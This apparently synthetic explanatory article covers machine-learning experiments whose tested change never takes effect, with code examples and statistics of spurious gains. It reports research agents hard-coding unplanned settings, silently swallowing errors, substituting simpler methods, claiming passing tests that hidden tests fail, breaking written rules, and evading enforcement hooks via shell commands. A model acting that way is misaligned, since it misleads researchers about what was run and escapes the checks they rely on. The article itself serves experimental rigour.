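# Experiments in which the tested intervention never takes effect

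## What happens to a result when the tested change is never applied

Much of machine-learning research consists of controlled comparisons, in which a researcher changes one thing about a system and measures whether it does better or worse on a test. The change is called the intervention. Each version of the experiment is a condition. The baseline condition leaves the system as it was, and at least one other condition includes the intervention. The outcome is the number compared across conditions, such as the percentage of test questions that a language model answers correctly. Chance affects almost all of these experiments, because training usually starts from random weights and a language model draws each piece of its answer from a probability distribution. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and a program that runs twice from the same seed makes the same random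 draws.

An intervention may never take effect because the program ignores the setting that should switch it on, the code meant to alter one part of a neural network is attached to a part the network doesn't use, or a training run fails to update the intended weights. The program still finishes and prints two similar scores, so the researcher records a null result (no detectable difference between conditions), even though the experiment compared a system with itself.

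A no-op is an operation that runs, or seems to, and changes nothing. The usual cause is a silent bug, which *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines as a fault that causes wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. Such faults are hard to notice in machine learning because a language model that never receives the intervention still works and gets an ordinary score, whereas an accounting program that skips a step usually produces wrong totals that somebody notices.

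The problem has become more important as language models take over experimental work. A research agent is a language model that writes experiment code, runs it and reports the results with little human help. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline of six modules, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that generated ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, judged the output, revised the plan and outlined a paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-authored research accepted.

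Some evidence suggests that agents are poor at noticing their own silent faults. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) covers bug reports on four agent projects, and silent errors are the most common symptom, with 108 reports. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, agents that had already failed a stage finished 713 later stages with their own tests passing, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Silent faults are harder to catch in an experiment than in programming tasks with a known right answer, because nobody has a hidden test that contains the true effect.

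### The chain from request to measured output

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a written instruction to check each calculation raises a language model's score on 500 arithmetic questions. Four things must happen before the agent can learn anything from the score.

1. The instruction is requested: the plan, or the command that starts the run, names it.
2. It is configured: the settings that the running program holds in memory contain the text of the instruction.
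3. It is executed: the lines of code that place the instruction before each question run, and they run in the trials where they should.
4. It reaches the measured output: the answers that the scoring script reads come from the prompts that contained the instruction.

Any of these links can break without an error message. The agent may misspell the name of an option, so the program falls back to an empty default. The settings may be right, but the evaluation code builds its prompts through a different function. Or the model may receive the instruction, but the scoring script loads a file of answers left over from the baseline run. In each case, the two conditions are effectively the same program, and deleting the instruction would not change any scored answer. A usable definition of a no-op intervention is one that could be deleted without changing any scored answer.

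In Trehan and Chopra's baseline runs, the plans fixed the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training. The coding agent often did not look them up and wrote its own values into the code, with comments, so its supervisors could no longer tell which condition was which. Adding a configuration file and an instruction to consult it helped only in part. Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to catch this kind of mismatch. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which presents a system for checking draft papers, reports that in AI-assisted drafts the optimizer, architecture or training set-up described in the text commonly differs from the one in the code, and that reviewers rarely open the code.

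The code for the intervention may not exist. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 95 mismatches between method and code in 25 AI-written papers. In 49 of the 95, a component that the paper described was missing, half-written, or replaced by a trivial fallback. In another 37, the code ran a different class of algorithm from the one in the text. More rarely, the code used the version that the paper had labelled as the rejected alternative. These counts cover only flagged mismatches, so they give no rate for AI-written papers in general, but they do suggest that missing code is an ordinary reason for an intervention never to take effect.

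An intervention can also fail to run even when the code is correct. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) evaluates policies for when to send adversarial feedback to a coding agent working on problems with contradictory tests. The feedback encourages the agent to make forbidden edits to the tests. One policy sends feedback only to agents that have already received some. Every agent starts with none, so the policy never sends any, and its gain is zero by definition. Runs can also end before the intervention is due. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, therefore records separately whether a run reached the intervention point and whether the message arrived.

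### Four situations behind a flat result

A null result from the arithmetic experiment is compatible with four states of affairs, and each calls for a different next step.

If the instruction was never applied, the experiment provides no information about the idea, and the agent should fix the code and run it again.

The tested change may have been applied in the wrong place. For example, the text may have been added to the worked examples instead of the scored questions. The two conditions then still differ, so the score may move. Any movement comes from a different intervention than the one the write-up describes, so this error can produce false positives as well as false nulls.

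A change may be applied in the right place but too weakly to have an effect. This is a familiar problem with steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength, to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too small for some inputs and too large for others. A null result at one strength is therefore evidence about that strength only.

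Finally, the instruction may have been applied correctly and had no effect. Only in this situation does the flat score count against the idea.

It is easy to confuse an intervention that was too weak with a behavior that can't be changed. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes an attempt to stop the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from claiming that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The error appeared with one prompt format but not another, so the experimenters recorded the activations of eight neurons under each format, took the difference as a steering vector, and added it at strengths from 0 to 10. The attempt failed completely, which the paper treats as "strong evidence for irremediable entanglement" between the error and the model's correct handling of decimals. But most of the eight neurons had nearly identical activations under the two formats, and the paper describes the vector for the neuron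 at issue as too small to be effective. A vector that small would fail whether or not the neurons were entangled, so I do not think this experiment can distinguish between the two explanations.

An experiment can show no difference for more than one reason. In one of the attempts by Trehan and Chopra, the plan called for differentiable tree search, a planning method, inside a learned model of the environment. The training loop completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the tree search with a simpler, more familiar method. The experiment then compared this substitute with the baseline on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must cross ice without falling into holes. Both had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, from a single seed. The planned intervention was never tested, and the game was too easy for it to have shown an advantage anyway. Releasing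 the code would not have fixed this. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that open code and results don't settle whether the design could have falsified the hypothesis.

### What a no-op does to the numbers

The simplest case is a program with a fixed seed and fully deterministic code. The baseline and the no-op condition then make the same draws from the same probabilities, all 500 answers match character for character, and the difference in score is exactly zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls seed-fixing a brittle way to remove noise because it works only on the exact same model. A no-op leaves exactly that. Had the instruction arrived, the probabilities would have shifted, and the two runs would usually have diverged within a few words of an answer. (Determinism is a real condition here. Hardware that adds numbers in a varying order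 can break exact equality even between identical runs.)

Most evaluations of language models draw fresh random answers in each condition, and then a no-op does not look like zero. Let the model's true accuracy be 70% and let each condition answer its own random draw of 500 questions, with every answer independent of the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy, which is the typical size of its chance error, as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here that is

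√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points.

The difference between two conditions inherits chance error from both:

√(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points.

The difference between two runs of the same system follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard error of 2.9 points. On average the runs differ by about 0.8 standard errors, or 2.3 points, and in about a third of cases they differ by more than 2.9 points. They tie exactly in roughly one comparison out of 36. A researcher whose change was never applied will therefore usually see a small effect, and half the time it will favour the intervention.

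*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a deliberate no-op, in which researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena in March 2025 without telling its operators that the copies were identical. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking built from human votes between pairs of models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The gap was well within the stated uncertainty of about 20 points on each score, but someone who looked only at the ranking would have seen one copy as the better model.

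The 2.9-point figure is based on treating all 1,000 answers as independent. Usually both conditions are tested on the same questions, which tends to reduce the noise. Miller shows that comparing the conditions question by question removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others, provided the two models broadly agree on which ones are hard. In a no-op, both conditions use the same model, so the agreement is perfect.

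How much noise remains depends on how the difficulty is spread. If the model had a 70% chance on every question, using the same questions for both runs would not reduce the noise. If it always got the same 350 right and the same 150 wrong, two runs would never differ. Wang finds that benchmarks tend towards the second pattern, with many questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right, and he fits this with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution of difficulty. Multiple-choice tests on which a model is close to guessing do not follow this pattern. For one model sampled twice, the variance of the per-question difference is twice the average of u(1 − u), where u is the chance of answering each question correctly. Under the Beta distribution this is p(1 − p), or 0.21, half the value for separate questions. The standard error of the difference falls from 2.9 to 2.05 points, and the typical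 difference from 2.3 to 1.6.

When both conditions use the same questions, all the remaining noise in a no-op comes from sampling answers, and sampling more answers per question reduces it. Ten answers per question in each condition would bring the standard error down to about 0.65 points.

Failures of independence can also increase the noise in a result. The reading test DROP asks several questions about the same passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error of a score. If every condition involves a new training run, training adds variation that a single evaluation does not reveal. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the nq evaluation, more of these pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, and on HellaSwag, fewer did. A fine-tuning experiment with a no-op intervention makes the same kind of comparison, so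 the arithmetic above may understate how large its spurious effect can be. *SERA* (2026), on training coding agents, reports cases in which different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best.

### The best of eight no-ops

Research agents usually test more than one variant. An agent might write eight versions of the instruction and report the one with the highest score, even though the same broken link discarded all eight.

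*Phantom Evidence* (2026) sets out the relevant distribution. If m independent results each follow a standard bell curve around zero, then the best of them lies below a value t only when all m do, and the probability of that is Φ(t)^m, where Φ(t) is the probability that a single result lies below t. For m = 8 the mean of this distribution is 1.42 standard errors. The standard error that applies is the 2.05 points of a single condition, since all eight variants face the same baseline and the baseline's own error averages out to zero. On average, then, the best no-op beats the baseline by

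1.42 × 2.05 = 2.9 points.

This equals the standard error of a difference only by coincidence, because 1.42 is close to the square root of 2. An agent that reran the baseline for every variant and reported the largest gap would do worse, with an average spurious gain of 4.1 points. The problem doesn't depend on scores following a bell curve. If the baseline and eight variants are identical systems, the best variant will beat the baseline eight times in nine, ignoring ties.

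| Set-up (true accuracy 70%, 500 questions per condition) | Standard error of the difference | Typical difference | Average lead of the best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate questions, independent answers | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Same questions, difficulty spread as in the Beta model | 2.05 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Same questions, same seed, deterministic code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All entries are in percentage points.)

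GEPA and SkillOpt are methods that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the versions that score best. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how large a gain each method would show if none of its rewrites were better than the starting text. For GEPA on the question-answering test HotpotQA, with nine candidates and 100 questions, the simulated best-of-nine gain had a median of 2.6 points and exceeded 4.6 points one time in twenty. GEPA's recorded gain was 1.3 points. The paper also gives a rougher estimate of 3.8 points, which matches the common approximation of √(2 ln k) standard errors for k candidates. That approximation is too high when k is small. For the eight instructions above, it would give 4.2 points, while the exact answer is 2.9.

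GEPA's candidates did reach the model, but a change that has no effect produces the same selection noise as one that is never applied. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) shows how this noise affects results over many rounds. It rescored every version produced by eight runs of GEPA and eight of a SkillOpt variant on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, using eight attempts per task instead of the original one. The scores recorded during the runs had risen although the agents' capability had not improved.

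Repeating the whole exercise offers less protection than expected. *The random analyst* (2026) derives that the best of many null results varies less between repetitions than a single result does. In the arithmetic example, the score of the best of eight variants has a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, against 2.05 for a single variant. Two laboratories that each report their best instruction will therefore tend to agree more closely than two that each tested one, but the scores they report will be too high by 2.9 points on average. This depends on always picking the highest score, since picking the largest change in either direction gives a mixture of spurious gains and losses with no stable bias.

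An agent that builds on its own best results can carry forward a false gain from a no-op, a change that was never applied. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that shares a current best program, which each new program must beat. If a no-op wins by luck, every later program is compared against an inflated score. The system therefore accepts a gain outright only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation of a single run, and requires a second seed for smaller gains. This rule is sensible but not strict. The difference between two runs of the same program has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one run, so a no-op passes the upper threshold about 8% of the time, provided the best program's recorded score was not itself lucky. In a system that tries hundreds of variants, such false gains will be common.

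### Delivery in only some of the trials

Between a full no-op and a working intervention lies the case where the change reaches some trials and misses others. Let μ be the average outcome in the baseline, τ the average effect of the intervention in the trials that receive it, and f the fraction of trials that do. Trials that miss the intervention behave like the baseline. The average in the intervention condition is then

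f(μ + τ) + (1 − f)μ = μ + fτ,

and the difference from the baseline is fτ. An intervention that adds 10 points and reaches a quarter of the trials shows 2.5 points, which is less than the standard error in the arithmetic example. A complete no-op is the case f = 0.

Some interventions are designed to act on only part of the treatment group. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that intervenes when a coding agent misbehaves. In its live A/B test, the system was switched on for the whole treatment group but acted only in trajectories where it detected misbehaviour, so any average over the group mixes trajectories it changed with others it didn't. The τ in the formula is then the effect in the trajectories where the system acted, and the effect may differ in the rest.

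Dilution makes an effect much harder to detect, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. With 500 questions per condition, an 8-point effect passes the usual 5% significance test about four times in five. If the change reaches only half of the trials, the average effect falls to 4 points, and the experiment needs 2,000 questions per condition for the same chance of detecting it. If the change reaches a quarter of the trials, it needs 8,000. A strong effect in a few trials and a weak effect in all of them can give the same average, so telling them apart requires a record of which trials received the change.

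With such a record, a researcher can divide the observed difference by f to recover τ, but this also divides the standard error by f, so the result is no more significant. Dropping the trials that missed the intervention breaks the comparison if the trials that received it differ from the others in some further way. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem in *The Implementation Lottery*, an audit of how automated research judges ideas. Across 31 prediction tasks on tabular data, they compared the code that the selection process had picked with fresh, independent implementations of the same frozen idea. One analysis was by intention to treat, a term from medical trials for counting every case as assigned, whatever it received. In that analysis, the picked code kept an advantage of about 0.4 accuracy points. Another analysis took into account whether programs were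 faithful to the idea. There, the advantage for programs written by the more autonomous of two kinds of agent was 0.33 points, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers removed a single task.

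## Settings that are accepted but never used

The arithmetic experiment needs only one setting, the text of the instruction. A researcher might start the second condition with the command `python eval.py --run-name check-v1 --instruction "Check each calculation."` and leave the instruction out for the baseline. In a short Python program, the setting could travel like this:

```python
parser = argparse.ArgumentParser()
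parser.add_argument("--run-name")
parser.add_argument("--instruction", default="")
args = parser.parse_args()
json.dump(vars(args), open(args.run_name + ".json", "w"))   # saved configuration

def build_prompt(question, instruction=""):
    return instruction + "\n" + question

prompts = [build_prompt(q, args.instruction) for q in questions]
```

The program reads the options, saves them in a file named after the run, and places the instruction before each question. This version works, but it saves the file before it builds any prompt and doesn't later check that the prompts match the file. The run name and the saved file record the value the researcher requested, which may differ from the value the program used.

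### Losing the setting inside the program

Suppose an agent tidies the last line and drops an argument:

```python
prompts = [build_prompt(q) for q in questions]
```

Python doesn't raise a missing-argument error because `build_prompt` uses an empty string as the default instruction. Both conditions now send the same prompts. The results table still has a row for check-v1, and the saved file still contains "Check each calculation.", because the code that reads the option is intact.

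In real code, a flag often passes through several steps before it takes effect. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes an ablation (a run with one component removed) that hides the record of earlier trials from a team of research agents. A command-line flag sets an environment variable, which is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts, and setting that variable has to close three channels through which the record reaches the agents. If the code closed only two, the run would still finish, but its result would be for a weaker ablation than the one in its name. Environment variables can also cause errors in the baseline, because their values are text and a program that checks only whether the variable is non-empty would treat "0" as "on". A researcher who set it to 0 for the baseline would then hide the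 record in both conditions.

Programmers can leave whole components unconnected in the same way. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a system in which one company's model audits experiments run by another's. A review of its code found a controller and a full verifier that nothing in the execution path used, along with a check that could never be triggered. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an open-source agent system and found a module that accepted a connection to a language model but never used it, so swapping in a better model there would have had no effect. The module instead filled in template sentences and attached a fixed confidence of 0.7.

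A setting can also disappear through a spelling mistake. Suppose the program takes its settings from a file instead of the command line:

```python
config = json.load(open("check-v1.json"))   # {"instuction": "Check each calculation."}
prompts = [build_prompt(q, config.get("instruction", "")) for q in questions]
```

The key in the file is missing an "r", so `get` finds no key called "instruction" and returns the empty string. The mistake is easy to miss because the sentence stored under the key is correct and the key's name is almost right. Command-line options are safer because Python's standard option parser stops the program if it finds an unknown option, unless the programmer has chosen the variant that sets unknown options aside.

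Strict checking can reject valid settings. The R machine-learning library mlr stops by default when a user sets a parameter that is missing from its own list. That list can lag behind the algorithms the library wraps, so users can turn the check off to set a new parameter. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016) warns that the "quiet" option also hides typing errors.

Python has a similar loophole in the catch-all parameter, which collects any named argument that a function does not list:

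```python
def build_prompt(question, instruction="", **kwargs):
    return instruction + "\n" + question

prompts = [build_prompt(q, instructions=args.instruction) for q in questions]
```

The call passes the text as `instructions`, in the plural, so it goes into `kwargs` and is never used. Programmers add catch-all parameters so that several functions can share one set of options, even if some options apply only to some of the functions. This fault is harder to see than the dropped argument because the line that builds the prompts does pass the instruction, and a log message just before the call would print it.

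Sometimes the library raises an error and the agent's own code hides it. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) traces a run in which a research agent passed an outdated early-stopping argument to LightGBM, a library for decision-tree models. LightGBM raised an error, but the agent had wrapped the call in a handler that silently caught it, and the agent kept writing the same call into new drafts. Only 2 of its 74 drafts were valid. When a second component recorded the error and banned the pattern, 31 of 39 drafts were valid, and the final score on held-out data rose from 0.875 to 0.952 (where 0.5 is chance). This is one run of one competition, and the hidden error wasted search rather than producing a false null result. If the handler had responded to the error by training without early stopping, the drafts would have run with the setting ignored.

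A later step can also replace a value that arrived correctly:

```python
config = vars(args)
json.dump(config, open(args.run_name + ".json", "w"))
config.update(json.load(open("task_defaults.json")))   # contains "instruction": ""
prompts = [build_prompt(q, config["instruction"]) for q in questions]
```

The programmer meant the defaults to fill in missing settings, but `update` also overwrites every key that the configuration shares with the defaults. The program saves the configuration one line before the overwrite, so the saved file doesn't show the settings the run used.

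A setting's value can also change outside the program. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific code into tasks for agents, declared in its task files that the agents had no open network access. Nineteen set-up scripts changed that declaration to "public", so the task files did not describe the containers that ran. A later inspection of 5,314 trials found 455 commands aimed at the original code sources. It confirmed 21 successful downloads, and 13 of the trials with confirmed downloads had counted as solved. These few confirmed cases are a poor guide to the overall effect of the missing restriction, because the inspection could count only the downloads it could confirm.

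An article published by the technology publisher O'Reilly describes overnight agent experiments that are a partial example of this problem. Its author left an agent to edit a training script, run five-minute experiments and keep any change that lowered the model's error. The agent ran 40 experiments, keeping nine and discarding 28, while three crashed. Each time the agent saved the script, a linter, a tool that checks and reformats code automatically, changed a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent checked the changes recorded in Git, the version-control system, but not the file that ran. The experiments finished with plausible numbers, and the author noticed the problem only after experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping. The author estimated that about four hours of computing were wasted.

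Whether an experiment in that run was a no-op depends on what it tested. An attempt to raise the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.5 would have been a no-op, because the linter reversed the change before training began. An experiment on weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did test weight decay, but at a learning rate the agent had not chosen. If the previous best program had run at 0.5, comparing the two also mixed the effect of weight decay with that of the learning rate. The plateau is weak evidence that the linter hurt the search, because improvements usually become rarer as a search goes on, and the author reports no rerun with the linter switched off.

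One setting in a file can override another. In Claude Code, the `effortLevel` key sets how hard the model reasons by default. Anthropic documents that if the same file also contains a level the user saved for a particular model, Claude Code uses the saved level. A researcher who compares "low" with "high" by editing `effortLevel` could therefore run both conditions at the saved level, even though the two settings files differ as planned.

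Hard-coded constants do the same job with less machinery. A programmer or agent often puts in a temporary value to get a program running, and then forgets to replace it:

```python
INSTRUCTION = ""   # temporary, until the command-line option works
prompts = [build_prompt(q, INSTRUCTION) for q in questions]
```

A program can accept and save a setting that has no effect. In an audit of one system, Chen and colleagues sort ineffective parts into three types, ranging from parts that are never called to parts that run without effect. Two modules received a constant that indicated success on every call, whether or not anything had succeeded. In another module, five different values of a control setting all led to the same output. An experimenter who varied that setting would see no change in the output and might conclude that the system is robust to changes in it.

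The last of these faults involves a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves the cost of asking the model again:

```python
key = (model_name, question)          # the instruction is missing from the key
if key not in cache:
    cache[key] = ask_model(build_prompt(question, args.instruction))
answer = cache[key]
```

If the baseline ran first and the cache looks up answers by question alone, the second condition reuses the baseline's answer to every question. The logs record a fast run, which is normal with a cache. If the program builds and logs its prompts before checking the cache, the logs even contain 500 prompts with the instruction. The scores tie exactly, which is a useful clue because exact ties are rare when each condition draws fresh answers. This clue disappears if the baseline run stopped early. With 400 of the 500 answers in the cache, the instruction reaches only the remaining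 100 questions, and its average effect shrinks to a fifth.

Caches also hide failures in software releases. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) reports that no new user could install the published version of a tool for rebuilding web applications. Earlier checks missed the fault because they ran on a machine whose cache already held the necessary files.

### Settings lost after they leave the program

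A program can also send the right value to a service that ignores it. Programs send requests to most hosted language models over the internet, through an interface called an API. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format so that customers can switch models by changing an address and a name. That format includes options that other providers lack, so a provider must either reject requests that use them or accept the requests and ignore the options.

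According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, most unsupported fields in its compatibility layer are "silently ignored rather than producing errors". Researchers might well want to test several of these settings.

| Setting in the request | What Anthropic's layer does | Comparison that becomes a no-op |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `reasoning_effort` | Ignores it | Low against high effort |
| `frequency_penalty`, `presence_penalty`, `logit_bias` | Ignores them | Any penalty or bias against none |
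| `temperature` above 1 | Caps it at 1 | 1.0 against 1.5 |
| `budget_tokens`, on models where the layer switches to adaptive thinking | Requires it but gives it no effect | A small thinking budget against a large one |
| `seed` | Ignores it | One seed against another |

A service that ignores a setting can still return an ordinary answer with no warning, and the program's log of the request will contain the setting because the program sent it. A researcher who relies on a fixed random seed may take any difference between two conditions as a sign that the tested instruction reached the model, but if the service ignores the seed, the answers will usually differ anyway.

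Providers have a practical reason to accept settings they don't use. Parallel, which sells web search for AI applications, accepts `temperature`, `top_p`, `max_output_tokens` and several other fields without acting on them, so that requests from a standard OpenAI client never fail validation. It also drops unknown fields, which keeps newer versions of the client working. But an experimenter who changes one of these settings gets no error showing that it had no effect.

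The behaviour can also change between versions. According to an older copy of Anthropic's documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, the layer ignored audio input and stripped it from the request. The current layer returns an error. A script that compared questions with and without an audio recording would once have produced a null result, but would now crash, which is much more useful.

Software that passes requests between an experiment and a model can also drop a setting. LiteLLM, a library that sends requests in one format to many companies' models, raises an error by default when a model does not support a parameter. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, the option `drop_params=True` makes it remove the parameter and send the rest of the request instead. An agent that gets the error can suppress it by setting this option. The option can also be set in the configuration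 of a shared proxy server, where the person who wrote the experiment may never look.

An experiment run through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to competing hosts of the same model, can apply an intervention to only some requests. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service by default doesn't require hosts to support every parameter, and it picks among the better hosts at random, weighted by measures such as price and speed. If some of those hosts ignore a parameter, the intervention reaches only the requests sent to the others. The share of requests it reaches is the f of the dilution formula, and it can change from day to day as prices and speeds change. Tool use and limits on answer length are partial exceptions, because they do influence OpenRouter's choice of host.

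For models that researchers run on their own computers, the vulnerable step is the chat template. This is a short piece of code, distributed with the model, that turns a list of messages into the single string of text that the model reads. Messages have roles, and the system message is the one that normally carries standing instructions. A simplified template with a gap might look like this:

```python
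text = ""
for message in messages:
    if message["role"] == "user":
        text += "Question: " + message["content"] + "\n"
    elif message["role"] == "assistant":
        text += "Answer: " + message["content"] + "\n"
```

A system message matches neither branch, so the string never includes it. A log of the message list would still contain the instruction, and the omission would be visible only in the final string.

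Anthropic's compatibility layer has a similar documented fault. It moves all system messages to the start of the conversation and joins them. If an experiment tests whether an instruction works better just before the twentieth question than at the start, both conditions send the model identical text. An experiment that compares having the instruction with not having it would still work.

### Instruction files and agent hooks that never load

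Coding agents take some of their settings from files. Claude Code, for example, reads project instructions from CLAUDE.md and can run agent hooks, which are scripts that it starts at fixed moments, such as before the agent writes to a file. Experiments on how to instruct or restrain agents often use these files as the intervention.

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets other programs run Claude Code, the `settingSources` option controls whether project files such as CLAUDE.md are loaded. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code features in the SDK*, the SDK loads the same project files as the command-line tool if a program omits the option, and none if the program passes an empty list. According to an older copy of the page, omitting the option loads no files. The same script can therefore include or leave out CLAUDE.md depending on the library version. Under the old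 default, a script meant to test the file might never have loaded it. Under the new one, a baseline script that relied on the old default would load the file, so both conditions would have the intervention.

Several related rules are easy to get wrong. The SDK has a preset named after Claude Code, but Anthropic notes that the preset does not control whether CLAUDE.md loads. Anthropic also says that the SDK reads project settings only from the working directory, not from the folders above it, so an agent started in a subfolder of the project does not get them. One program hard-coded the option as an empty list until a bug fix in May 2026 changed it "so CLAUDE.md loads again", according to the fix's description on Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks test coverage. In each case, the instruction file is in the project with the correct contents, and the version history shows that the researcher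 added it.

### What ran in the Rebuild Dossier trials

Fawcett encountered several of these faults at once. The tool under test extracts a specification and a set of tests from an existing web application and gives them to a coding agent, which rebuilds the application without seeing the original code. Under a written rule, the agent must build only what a failing test requires, one test at a time. One agent hook is meant to block writes to pages that have no tests, and another is meant to run the tests after each edit. Fawcett compared this package with a much simpler alternative, giving the agent the original source code and a single instruction.

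The larger test used Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and an online shop with 83 routes (web addresses that the application handles). In two of the three trials with the package, the agent broke the written rule by writing all 15 route files in a single burst, which lasted 69 seconds in one trial and 27 in the other. The third trial was only partly better. The agents with the simple instruction showed more restraint.

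The hooks, however, had never run. Fawcett had changed the testing hook to write a "heartbeat" file whenever it fired, and checked for the file every 20 seconds throughout the three trials, but it never appeared. The rebuilding agents were subagents, started by another agent session. Claude Code runs only the top-level session's hooks, so the hook files in the subagents' own directory had no effect. Before Fawcett added the heartbeat, there was no way to detect this afterwards, because a hook that never ran and a hook that found no violation both leave a clean settings file and no error.

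The blocking hook had two further faults. The list of pages to block was empty, because the tool counted a page as tested once it had generated any test for it, including tests it later judged too weak. In a notice added in October 2026, Fawcett also reports that the blocking script in the released tool crashed on every call, with an error that let the write go ahead. No released version enforced the rule until 22 September 2026. Each of the three faults was enough to disable the rule, so fixing only one would not have changed the result.

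Fawcett could not run the same trial in Claude Code with a hook confirmed to be live, because the available set-up had no automated way to start each trial as a separate top-level session. Fawcett got live hooks working in OpenCode, a different coding agent, with other models and a list of 19 forbidden pages. In three trials with the hook and three without it, the agent never tried to write a forbidden page, so the hook had nothing to block. In four more trials, Fawcett told the agent to attempt a forbidden write. The hook blocked both attempts made through the editing tools but missed both made through shell commands.

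In the abstract, Fawcett interprets the loss on the shop application as "pointing to the check mechanism", a stronger conclusion than the trials support. The agents with the package had the specification without enforcement, and they lost to agents that had the original source code, so the comparison does not involve the hooks. The OpenCode trials also give some reason to doubt that working hooks would have prevented the loss. One agent in those trials wrote 19 route files in 29 seconds with the hook running, because the hook controlled which files the agent could write but not their order. In the October notice, Fawcett withdraws the claim of mechanical enforcement, including the one in the paper's title.

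## Steering and ablation applied in the wrong place or too late

Many experiments change a model's internal computation instead of its settings. Some use steering, as in the attempt to correct the claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Others use ablation, which may replace a component's output with zeros. Both usually rely on a hook, a function that is attached to part of a neural network and can read or replace that part's output. These hooks are unrelated to the agent hooks in Fawcett's trials, but they can fail just as silently.

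A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds a result to it. Layers use attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

*Implementing activation steering*, a beginner's guide on LessWrong, divides the method into three steps. The researcher chooses a layer and a part of that layer, defines a vector (in the simplest case, the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate"), and adds the vector while the model runs. The last step takes about two lines of code, and most of the errors described in this section occur there.

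### How a hook changes a layer's output

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, represents a network as modules nested inside one another. A layer is a module, and so is the attention part inside it. A steering hook can be this short:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    return output + strength * vector

handle = model.layers[16].register_forward_hook(steer)
```

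From then on, the following happens every time the model runs:

1. The model's code calls the layer as if it were a function, `layer(hidden)`.
2. PyTorch runs the layer's `forward` method, which does the computation and produces an output.
3. PyTorch passes that output to each hook on the layer.
4. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the output. If a hook returns `None`, PyTorch keeps the original.
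5. The next layer receives the result.

PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) confirms that a value returned by a hook replaces the original for the rest of the computation. In its example, a small layer turns a row of three numbers into −0.5059, −0.8158 and 0.2390. With one hook that adds 1 to the input and another that adds the input to the output, the same row gives −1.0980, 0.6396 and 0.4666. Removing both hooks restores the original output.

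Mistakes in removing the hook can also cause a no-op. A program that calls `handle.remove()` before the scored run compares the baseline with itself. If it never calls `remove()` and runs the baseline second, both conditions include the steering vector.

### Edits that never reach the next layer

The simplest error is a missing `return`:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    output = output + strength * vector
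```

The addition creates a new tensor (an array of numbers) and assigns it to the local variable `output`. The function specifies no return value, so Python returns `None`. PyTorch then keeps the layer's original output, and the new tensor is lost. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* lists the permitted return values of a hook as "None or modified output", so returning `None` triggers no warning.

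The statement `output += strength * vector` works without a `return` because it changes the existing tensor in memory, and the next layer receives that same tensor. An agent that rewrites `+=` as `output = output + ...` can therefore disable the intervention in a working experiment.

PyTorch once raised an error if a forward hook returned anything, according to library code that a user quotes in the forum thread *Modify output forward hooks*, from around version 1.1. The documentation already allowed hooks to change an output. An intervention that returned a changed output would therefore have crashed instead of producing what looked like a null result.

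A hook can also be correct and never run. Suppose an agent writes its own loop over the layers so that it can save intermediate results:

```python
for layer in model.layers:
    hidden = layer.forward(hidden)
```

This loop runs step 2 but skips steps 3 and 4 because it calls `forward` directly. According to PyTorch's *Module*, calling the module runs its hooks, while calling `forward` "silently ignores them". Replacing `layer.forward(hidden)` with `layer(hidden)` fixes the problem.

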